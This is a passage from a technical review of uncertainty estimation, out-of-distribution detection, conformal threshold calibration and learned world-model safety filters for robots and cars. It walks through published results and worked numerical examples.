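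The result changes if the training data contain even a few examples of B. If one input in 10,000 is of kind B, the expected uncertainty is still 0.90 bits after 1,000 examples but practically zero after 100,000. A very large dataset may therefore remove the uncertainty about rare inputs but not about those that never occur in it.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty vanishes if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. The paper also notes that this uncertainty can remain large on OOD inputs, because the training data don't constrain the predictions there. Both statements can be true only if some of the parameters that affect predictions on OOD inputs never converge.

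Whether a Gaussian process's variance stays high away from the data depends on the kernel. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (Vazquez and Bect, 2009) shows that with a Matérn kernel, noise-free measurements drive the variance at a point to zero only if they come arbitrarily close to that point. With the roughest Matérn kernel, $e^{-d/\ell}$, the variance one length scale beyond the edge of the measured region stays at 0.86 of its prior value, however densely the drone samples the region.

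With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance goes to zero everywhere once the measurements fill any region, however small. This kernel assumes functions so smooth that their values in one region determine them everywhere else. Ten exact measurements packed very closely around one point reduce the variance three length scales away to 0.41, and 20 reduce it to 0.001. But the reduction relies on tiny differences between neighbouring values, which even slight noise would hide. With a realistic number of noisy measurements, the variance far from the data stays high, as in the earlier examples.

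The unlimited-data argument doesn't prove that epistemic uncertainty is useless for detecting new inputs. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it used a linear layer on fixed features, and the argument does hold for that kind of model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found that attaching a Bayesian last layer to a frozen network separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty more than ten times worse than training the whole network together.

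Their practical warning may still be right, because engineers use estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than its exact value. Young proves that if training leads every network in an ensemble to the same best predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even where the true epistemic uncertainty remains positive. If the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement depends on the scale of their random starting weights. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images. That fits the view that Bayesian scores help most when data are scarce, but Raina and Schmah didn't test whether the advantage disappears with more data.

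### Predicting mistakes instead of origins

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector doesn't need to identify where an input came from if it predicts when the model will be wrong. A car should slow down for a blurred figure that may be a pedestrian or a cyclist, even though such figures are common in its training data.

Good evidence for this comes from robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested whether uncertainty predicts such a robot's failures when objects, their positions or the surroundings change. The uncertainty score had an average AUROC of 0.866 over 12 sets of tasks, compared with 0.814 for a method that samples several possible actions. Detectors based on the novelty of the robot's internal representations gave very uneven results.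 The paper suggests that this is because a robot can succeed in a situation that looks new. However, the uncertainty score reached only 0.640 on one set of tasks with moved objects, and its alarms came later on average than the sampling method's.

The best score also depends on the purpose. Hofman and colleagues' comparison favoured mutual information for OOD detection, but they recommend total uncertainty for deciding when to abstain, computed with the same loss that measures the mistakes. Ambiguous inputs cause errors, so including ambiguity in the score helps with abstention even though it interferes with OOD detection.

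This reply works well for the ambiguous ImageNet images and the captions that BART could probably label, but less well for new classes. Any label the model gives an image from a new class is wrong, so if the uncertainty is low, the score has missed both the mistake and the new class.

How much this matters depends on how often new classes occur and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show new classes and that the classifier mislabels 20% of the familiar ones. It makes 1,980 mistakes on familiar images and 100 on new ones. At the average rate in Li and colleagues' tests, the detector would miss 66 or 67 of the 100 new images. A score that predicts mistakes on familiar images well would prevent far more errors than a perfect novelty detector. But the mistakes on new images may matter most if one of those images shows a kangaroo on a motorway.

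It makes sense to use both a label-uncertainty score and a separate OOD score. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which classifies recordings of brain activity, reports that label uncertainty works well on familiar recordings, while a separate OOD detector protects against confident mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Combining them gave the best accuracy, both on familiar data alone and on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why one score may not distinguish label uncertainty from unfamiliar input. When some training labels are wrong, a group of low-confidence mistakes on familiar images gets the same scores as OOD images. An engineer who sees only the score can't tell whether to correct the labels or stop the system.

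Uncertainty can also make decisions more cautious without any verdict about novelty. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, count how many training examples have features similar to those of a new input, giving closer ones more weight. If this weighted count is e and the local estimate of the class probabilities is $\hat p$, the method keeps every distribution p that satisfies

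$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and α sets how implausible a distribution may be. Suppose the estimate gives a 90% chance that the road is clear, and α is 0.05. With a count of 300, the lowest probability in the set is about 0.85. With a count of 3 it is 0.24, and a cautious car would brake. Löhr and colleagues report that their approach avoided catastrophic decisions, including under distribution shift, at little cost in average performance. It still relies on the network's features, so a kangaroo with the features of a pedestrian would get a high count.

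The scores often work well on inputs that are very different from the training data, as DDU's did on the far-OOD images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument, which explains why engineers can't count on the scores for new classes that resemble the known ones. For example, a score that helps detect a broken camera can still miss an animal that stands upright.

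### Large language models

All of these tests require knowing what the training data contain. Anyone can list the classes in CIFAR-10, but the developers of most large language models don't publish their training data, and the data are so vast that it would be hard to check whether they include a given question or a close paraphrase of it.

Pretraining already causes this difficulty for image classifiers. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, with hardly any change in accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already been trained on images of those classes. ImageNet-OOD was new to them only because the final stage of training left it out.

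Studies of language models often define OOD in the same relative way. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats the data used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, as in-distribution. Its method adapts a language model by training a small number of extra weights and learning a probability distribution over them. The OOD tests are science questions and exam questions on computer science, engineering, law and health. The method had the best accuracy on five of these six sets. Its probabilities also matched its accuracy most closely on three of the four exam subjects, though a method applied after training did better on the smaller shifts. These results are useful for judging reliability on other subjects, but they don't show that the model can detect when a question is new, and its pretraining data may have included similar questions.

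Recognising unfamiliar questions might not be desirable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a language model that flagged every unfamiliar legal question would avoid false confidence but might not be useful. People use these models largely because they can answer questions nobody has asked in quite the same form.

Some researchers therefore measure uncertainty that calls for a particular response, whatever the training data contained. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, consider prompts such as "Who won the race?", which don't say which race the user means. They split the total uncertainty about the answer into three parts:

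- Specification uncertainty is the part that would disappear if the user clarified the prompt.
- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains after clarification.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model.

If the user is equally likely to mean either of two races with different winners, and the model is certain who won each, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is specification uncertainty. The model should ask which race the user means. If the race is clear but two results are equally likely, the whole bit is residual uncertainty, and asking won't help. The standard decomposition counts the uncertainty as aleatoric in both cases.

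Vashurin and colleagues estimate these parts by generating possible clarifications and comparing the answers. They tested a small Gemma model, an open language model from Google, on 1,000 pairs of questions, each made up of an intact question and a version with information missing. Specification uncertainty identified the incomplete version with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the residual part and 0.52 for the epistemic part. The ordinary aleatoric score, which needs no clarifications, did almost as well, at 0.74. On a separate set of naturally ambiguous questions, specification uncertainty reached 0.66, while the ordinary score was no better than chance, at 0.50. The residual part was the most informative of the three for predicting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question.

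## Setting the threshold: what can be guaranteed about false alarms and misses

Using an uncertainty score as an alarm requires a threshold, which engineers usually have to choose without examples of the inputs that should set off the alarm. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only familiar data and limits the rate of false alarms.

### Calibrating on familiar data

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a procedure for detecting outliers that needs n familiar inputs not used in training and a false-alarm rate α that the engineer will accept.

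1. Compute the uncertainty score of each of the n inputs.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Flag any new input with a higher score.

With 99 scores and a target of 5%, k is 95. If these scores and the score of a new familiar input all come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%.

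This argument requires the 100 scores to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument holds however poorly the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even if the score is a random number. A detector that used random numbers would flag 5% of familiar inputs, as intended, but would also miss 95% of unfamiliar ones.

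Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, because it uses only familiar data to set the threshold. This is why the models in Li and colleagues' tests could keep false alarms at 5% and still miss most of the OOD images.

Even the bound on false alarms fails if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that 90% of a car's calibration images show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and that the threshold flags 2% of the daytime images and 32% of the night images, for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. If the car then drives at night half the time, the rate rises to 17%. When engineers can name such groups in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each.

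The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but a robot uses only one. With 99 scores, the false-alarm rate for a particular set follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, so it has a 90% chance of lying between 2% and 9% and a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. With 999 scores, the 90% range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the term "bad calibration" event for a set that gives much worse coverage than intended.

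An engineer who wants more certainty about one particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With the 98th smallest of the 99 scores, the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is about 4%, but the detector will miss more unfamiliar inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a correction of this kind that holds for all thresholds at once.

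### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 40% of them and raises an alarm on 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 40 of the 535 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct.

The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged inputs that are actually familiar. Bates and colleagues show how to limit it for a batch of inputs. Each input gets a conformal p-value, which is one plus the number of the n calibration scores that are at least as high as the input's score, all divided by n + 1. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values in the batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

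With q = 10%, the procedure can flag 40 of 10,000 inputs only if their p-values are all 0.0004 or less, which requires at least 2,499 calibration scores. It is better suited to a bank that reviews a day's transactions together than to a car that must react to each input immediately.

Repeated checks cause a similar problem. A robot that checks its score 200 times per run, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, will average ten false alarms per familiar run. If the checks were independent, only about one run in 28,000 would have none. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run to at most 5%, even if the checks are dependent, the engineer could lower the rate to 0.025% per check, but this requires at least 3,999 calibration scores.

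### Bounding misses with examples of danger

If engineers have recordings of dangerous situations, they can calibrate on those instead. Suppose they have 19 such recordings and set the alarm to go off at any score equal to or above the lowest of the 19. The next dangerous situation's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so there is a 5% chance that it is the lowest and the alarm misses it. In general, the lowest miss rate engineers can guarantee with N recordings is 1/(N + 1), as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes.

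Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to driver warnings and robotic grasping. They report that the guarantee held in practice, with false alarms below 1% in many set-ups. A warning system that always sounded would also satisfy the guarantee, so whether the result is useful still depends on the quality of the score.

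Luo and colleagues also point out that the misses may be correlated. This hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but it may matter to a company whose fleet could fail together. The researchers found little correlation in two driving datasets.

The bound on misses covers only dangers exchangeable with the recorded ones. Nineteen recordings of cars cutting in, for example, provide no guarantee about how often the detector will miss a kangaroo on the road. No such calibration data exist for unanticipated inputs, which are the main reason to use an OOD detector.

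### Calibrating on whole runs

Successive measurements from a robot are strongly dependent. If all 99 calibration scores come from one drive on a sunny afternoon, they contain much less information than 99 scores from different drives.

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, restore exchangeability by taking one random step from each recorded pedestrian trajectory. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 4% and got 4.4% with their particular calibration set. The guarantee applies to one step at a time, so false alarms still add up during a run.

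The alternative is to reduce each run to a single number, which in the strictest version is its highest score. With 99 familiar runs, the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these highest scores, and at most 5% of new familiar runs then contain any false alarm. Dependence between steps no longer matters, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

But a single noisy measurement can determine the maximum. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses a high quantile of each run's scores instead. With the 95% quantile and runs of 200 steps, for example, the guarantee would be that at most ten steps exceed the threshold in at least 95% of familiar runs. This tolerates noise, but a robot that stops at the first alarm could still stop in nearly every run.

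A constant threshold may also fit some parts of a task badly. A score that is normal while a gripper touches a towel might be a warning sign while the arm moves through empty air. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) average the scores from successful runs at each moment and add a margin that also varies with time. The robot raises an alarm when its score leaves the resulting band.

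Calibrating on runs takes far more data, since a whole run counts as one example. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 5%. In *When World Models Lie*, a paper on robots that plan with learned models, Cao and Bansal (2026) had 30 calibration runs for their hardware tests. They chose to guarantee that in at least 75% of runs, no more than 25% of steps exceed the limit.

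The safety system itself can break exchangeability. When it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that may be absent from the calibration runs. If they are, the robot's later scores come from a different distribution, even if the surroundings have not changed.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

A robot that measures the outcome of each prediction can keep correcting its threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a way to do this without assuming exchangeability. In a robot, the score would be the prediction error, and the threshold would be the largest error the safety calculation allows for.

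At step t, the threshold is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors. If the new error exceeds it, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1, otherwise 0. The method then updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target rate of excessive errors and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each excessive error lowers α_t by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each error within the threshold raises α_t by 0.00025. One excessive error therefore offsets 19 errors within the threshold, and α_t stays level on average only if excessive errors occur 5% of the time.

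If α_t falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite. No error can then exceed it, so α_t must rise again. A similar argument applies above 1, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the updates add up to a bounded total, the average of $\mathrm{err}_t$ has to approach α:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

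This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including one chosen by an adversary. But it can take a long time to become informative, as the table shows for a starting level and target of 5%.

| Step size γ | Consecutive excessive errors before the threshold becomes infinite | Highest rate the bound allows over 200 steps | Steps until the bound is within one percentage point of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
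| 0.005 | 11 | 100% | 19,100 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 15% | 2,000 |

A larger step size makes the threshold respond faster but also fluctuate more. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that shrinking the step size at a suitable rate preserves the long-run guarantee and lets the threshold settle if the errors are independent draws from one distribution. But once the step size has shrunk, the robot will respond slowly to a sudden change.

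Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage and a step size of 0.005. During the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive method kept coverage near the target for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, while a fixed level did not. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A window can contain 50 coverage failures and still meet the target, even if all 50 fall in the worst weeks of the crisis.

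Likewise, if a robot makes ten excessive errors in 200 steps, the rate is exactly 5%, whether the errors are scattered through the run or fall on the last ten steps before a collision. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. A method could even achieve 95% coverage while ignoring the data, by allowing for every possible outcome on 19 of every 20 steps and for none on the twentieth.

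Adaptive conformal inference can also give a robot its smallest safety margin just before a danger. Suppose a robot with a step size of 0.05 makes 100 accurate predictions in a row on an easy stretch. Its level rises from 0.05 to 0.30, so the threshold drops to the 70% quantile of past errors. If the floor then becomes slippery, the robot starts with a small safety margin, which grows only after it observes errors above the threshold. Like the confidence threshold of Fisac and colleagues, the method can respond to a changed mapping only after the robot has experienced it.

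### The cost of stopping and the cost of continuing

These methods don't determine whether 5% is the right rate, because that depends on how harmful a needless stop is compared with a missed danger. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and assumes that a lower threshold catches more of the unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. It measures harm in units of one needless stop and treats every missed unfamiliar input as equally dangerous.

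| False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Needless stops | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 30 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never stop) | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 99 | 80 | 899 | 2,499 | 8,099 |
| 5% | 40% | 495 | 60 | 1,095 | 2,295 | 6,495 |
| 20% | 70% | 1,980 | 30 | 2,280 | 2,880 | 4,980 |
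| 100% (always stop) | 100% | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Among these options, 5% is best only if a miss is between about 20 and 50 times as bad as a needless stop. Above that range, the robot should accept more false alarms, although an even larger majority of its alarms will then be wrong. If a miss is more than 264 times as bad, the robot should not operate with this detector, because stopping every time is better than using any of the thresholds.

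In practice, engineers don't know what share of unfamiliar inputs a threshold will catch, but they can test how sensitive the result is to the threshold. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues' calibrated threshold led to a safety function that correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states to 85%. When setting the threshold too high does so much more damage than setting it too low, it makes sense to err on the low side.

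Conformal risk control, which *A Gentle Introduction* also explains, can limit an average loss, such as a delay, instead of a rate. Suppose needless stops delay a robot by up to ten minutes per run, and its operator accepts an average of one minute. With 99 calibration runs, the engineer picks the lowest threshold at which the average delay on those runs is at most 1 − 9/99, or 0.91 minutes. The basic method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. The total costs in the table fall and then rise, so limiting them requires a more general version of the method and data on misses.

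Cao and Bansal argue for caution because a failure is irreversible, while a robot that stops too early is still intact and can try again. This is persuasive for a robot arm at a table, but less so for a car, which may cause a crash if it stops on a motorway, or a quadrotor, which can't safely switch off in mid-air.

The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the threshold. When its predictions of a pedestrian become unreliable, Contreras and colleagues' simulated car switches to a controller that keeps clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed, instead of automatically stopping. If this response is half as disruptive as a full stop, each miss becomes twice as bad relative to a false alarm, and the engineer can set a lower threshold to catch more unfamiliar inputs.

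## Safety filters built on learned world models: predicted uncertainty against observed error

The framework of Fisac and colleagues needs a short list of measured state variables and an equation for how they change. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has neither, because its cameras deliver hundreds of thousands of pixel values and nobody has a good equation for how sweets slide around in a soft bag. "No spilling" is also hard to express as a distance to a boundary. A latent safety filter learns the state variables, how they change, and the measure of safety from recorded data, so the accuracy of its safety calculation depends on the accuracy of the learned model's predictions.

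### Computing a safety function inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start from a world model. Its encoder turns camera images into a latent state z, which is a long list of numbers, and its transition model predicts the next latent state ẑ′ from z and the robot's action a. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network l(z) learns to give positive values to the safe ones and negative values to the failures. It replaces the distance to the edge of the constraint set. The safety function then satisfies

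$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\;\; \max_a\, \mathbb E\big[V(\hat z')\big] \Big\}$$

This is the earlier reachability update without the adversarial disturbance, so it treats the world model's predictions as correct on average. The latent state has too many dimensions for a grid (544 in the simplest test), so reinforcement learning trains a neural network to approximate V on sequences that the world model generates. During operation, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action one step ahead. If V at the predicted state is at or below a small threshold, the safe policy takes over.

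Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, with a world model trained on 2,000 random drives. Starting from 250 states where escape was possible, the image-based safe policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, and a policy trained in the same way on the car's true state and equations avoided it 246 times. Learning from images therefore made the policy only slightly less successful here, where the training data covered nearly everything the car could do.

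In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one example, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while l(z) indicated failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20%.

In tests on a real robot arm, a controller that had learned to lift an open bag of Skittles by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four trials, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also prevented spills with differently coloured Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, neither of which was in its training data. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents weigh different amounts. The filter did not check whether its transition model's predictions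 were right, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects while the transition model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag.

### How a model imagines a safe outcome

Seo and colleagues give an example in which a world model wrongly predicts that a car will be safe. The model's training data contain no drives into a rectangular danger zone. When the model simulates the car steering into the zone, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere. The transition model has only learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, and none of them represents a car inside the zone.

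The safety calculation makes such errors worse because it selects the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose that all ten available actions lead to a crash. The model correctly predicts a value of −0.2 for nine of them but wrongly predicts a safe outcome, with a value of 0.5, for the tenth, which is absent from its training data. The maximum is then 0.5, so the filter classifies the state as safe, and its safe policy recommends the tenth action.

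Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives without any right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe when a right turn was the only way to keep the car safe.

### Treating uncertain transitions as failures

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, estimates how uncertain each imagined step is. Alongside the world model, they train an ensemble of K small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution $f_k$ for the next latent state, given the current state and action. The uncertainty score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

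$$u = H_2\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H_2(f_k),\qquad H_2(f)=-\ln\int f(z)^2\,dz$$

Like mutual information, the Jensen-Rényi divergence subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their mixture. It uses Rényi entropy of order 2 here because the exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians is fast enough to compute while the robot moves.

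For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

$$u = \ln 2 - \ln\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4s^2)}\right)$$

If the means coincide, u is zero however large the predicted noise is. If they differ, the same gap gives a larger u when both networks predict less noise. For means 1 apart, u is 0.12 at s = 1 and 0.67 at s = 0.25, close to its maximum of 0.69.

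Seo and colleagues add u to the latent state and set a threshold ε by conformal calibration on whole runs. They then replace l(z) with

$$\tilde l(z,u)=\min\big\{\,l(z),\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\,\big\}$$

where κ is a positive constant. A transition with u above ε now counts as a failure, just like a spilled bag. The calculation marks a state as unsafe if every course of action from it leads to a known failure or to a transition the ensemble is unsure about. The robot can therefore turn away from unfamiliar situations several steps in advance, as it did in the framework of Fisac and colleagues. But UNISafe relies on the world model's prediction for any transition below the threshold.

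In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even the safe policy's action has a score above the threshold. In a demonstration with the block-stacking game Jenga, the robot continued when a block had a new colour but stopped when the scene was drastically altered.

### Why UNISafe scores the transition

In the example of the imagined car, the predicted state is an ordinary safe position, so a detector that checks only this state would accept it, even though the combination of state and action that led to it is unfamiliar.

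Seo and colleagues tested this on a car whose 1,000 training drives never entered the danger zones. They built a safety function with each of several uncertainty scores and compared each function with the exact solution.

| Score | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 99% | 56% | 64% |
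| Density of state and action together | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Largest noise predicted by any network | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Variance of the networks' mean predictions | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Adding the action to the density estimate made a large difference. The Jensen-Rényi divergence was only slightly better than the simpler variance here, perhaps because this simulation contains little noise.

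*MEND* (2026) instead scores the predicted latent state itself. This state is a grid in which each cell describes one patch of the image, so the detector can locate an error and the method can correct only the suspicious cells. This suits predictions that distort part of the scene. If Seo and colleagues' argument is right, the method would probably have more trouble with an intact car that reappears in the wrong place.

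### How often UNISafe prevented failures

Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones by a car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. LatentSafe, their name for Nakamura and colleagues' filter, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of cases and LatentSafe in 63%. Across all starting positions, the two were nearly equal, at 97% and 98%. The difference in classification accuracy disappeared once the training data included 500 random drives. The uncertainty score therefore helped most when the data contained few examples of danger.

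The car test is easier than a real deployment because Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena, where driving was safe but unfamiliar. A real robot would not have that information.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. In the "hard" version, the blocks' size, weight and friction varied.

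| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished | Failure, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 52% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 49% |
| World model and filter trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 46% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | not reported |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 22% |

The version with ensemble variance had slightly fewer failures but left 28% of the trials unfinished. Ensemble variance doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge, so the filter also restricts the robot in familiar but noisy situations.

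The arm's controller in these trials had learned the task by trial and error. When Seo and colleagues replaced it with one that imitated recorded demonstrations, the arm failed in 44% of trials without a filter, 51% with LatentSafe and 15% with UNISafe. UNISafe also left 28% of trials unfinished. A filter that relies on a wrong model can lead to more failures than no filter, because its emergency actions may be unfamiliar to the model.

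A simpler method subtracts the uncertainty score from the reward while training the controller. A controller trained this way still failed in 63% of trials, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm played Jenga. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which contained failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse and let each filter intervene. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe was set to intervene earlier. The comparison covers only one task and one arrangement of blocks.

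Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The ensemble is separate from the world model, so its disagreement may not reflect the world model's own errors. They also assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

### When every network is wrong in the same way

Cao and Bansal tested what happens when that last assumption fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In their example, the car entered the zone at step 10, but the ensemble's score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

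The slippery zone changes the mapping that the networks learned, as did the fan that Fisac and colleagues switched on under their quadrotor. All the networks had learned the same speed from the same data, so they agreed on the wrong position. The latent state retains some information about earlier images, so a car that moves too fast could in principle produce an unfamiliar latent state, but in this test the effect was too weak to raise an alarm.

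A filter that monitors its own safety values also failed to detect the change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, propose ACoFi, which adjusts its intervention threshold during operation. In their own tests, it had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in OOD scenarios. ACoFi compares the predicted safety of an action with the value calculated one step later and becomes stricter if the prediction was too optimistic. In the slippery zone, this difference stayed at zero for several steps because both values came from a network trained on the same wrong model.

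Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another way for disagreement to stay low when predictions are wrong. They studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses in four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and running on two legs, and had it predict 50 steps ahead. They compared it with an ensemble that directly predicts a simulated runner's joint positions and speeds. From unfamiliar starting states, the comparison model's predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. The world model's predictions drifted back towards latent states that were common in training. The disagreement between its networks then fell, although the predicted motion no longer matched the true one.

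They judged the drift from plots and present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states by looking for the highest disagreement between the networks, so the experiment couldn't reveal any on which the networks agreed from the start.

UNISafe has some protection against this drift. Its safety function depends on the worst moment of an imagined sequence, so a single transition above the threshold marks the whole sequence as a failure, however familiar the later steps look. The protection fails if the sequence goes wrong through several small errors that each stay below the threshold.

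Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reach a more favourable conclusion about predicted uncertainty. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals, none of which requires labels or extra training:

- The model decodes its predicted latent state into an image and encodes the image again. A large difference between the two latent states is a warning.
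- The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps. A prediction that keeps changing in the later steps is a warning.
- The model repeats the prediction with different random noise. A large spread between the results is a warning.

After Hansen and Wang corrected for how much motion each task normally contains, all three signals rose with the actual prediction error on about 9,000 held-out sequences. The errors were concentrated where training data were sparse. Hansen and Wang conclude that such hallucinations are inherently a problem of data coverage.

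The held-out sequences came from the tasks the model was trained on, with the same dynamics. The experiment therefore supports using predicted uncertainty to find gaps in the training data, but it doesn't test whether that uncertainty can detect changed dynamics. Hansen and Wang also treat the spread between repeated predictions as epistemic uncertainty, although the spread would be large for any truly random outcome.

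### A filter that responds to measured errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the prediction error. At each step, the encoder infers the latent state $z_t$ from the new camera images, and the filter measures its distance from the state $\hat z_t$ that the model had predicted. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius q, with an upper limit $q_{\max}$ that comes from calibration runs. The filter then replaces the safety value of the next predicted state with the worst value within that radius:

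$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\,\le\,\min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z)$$

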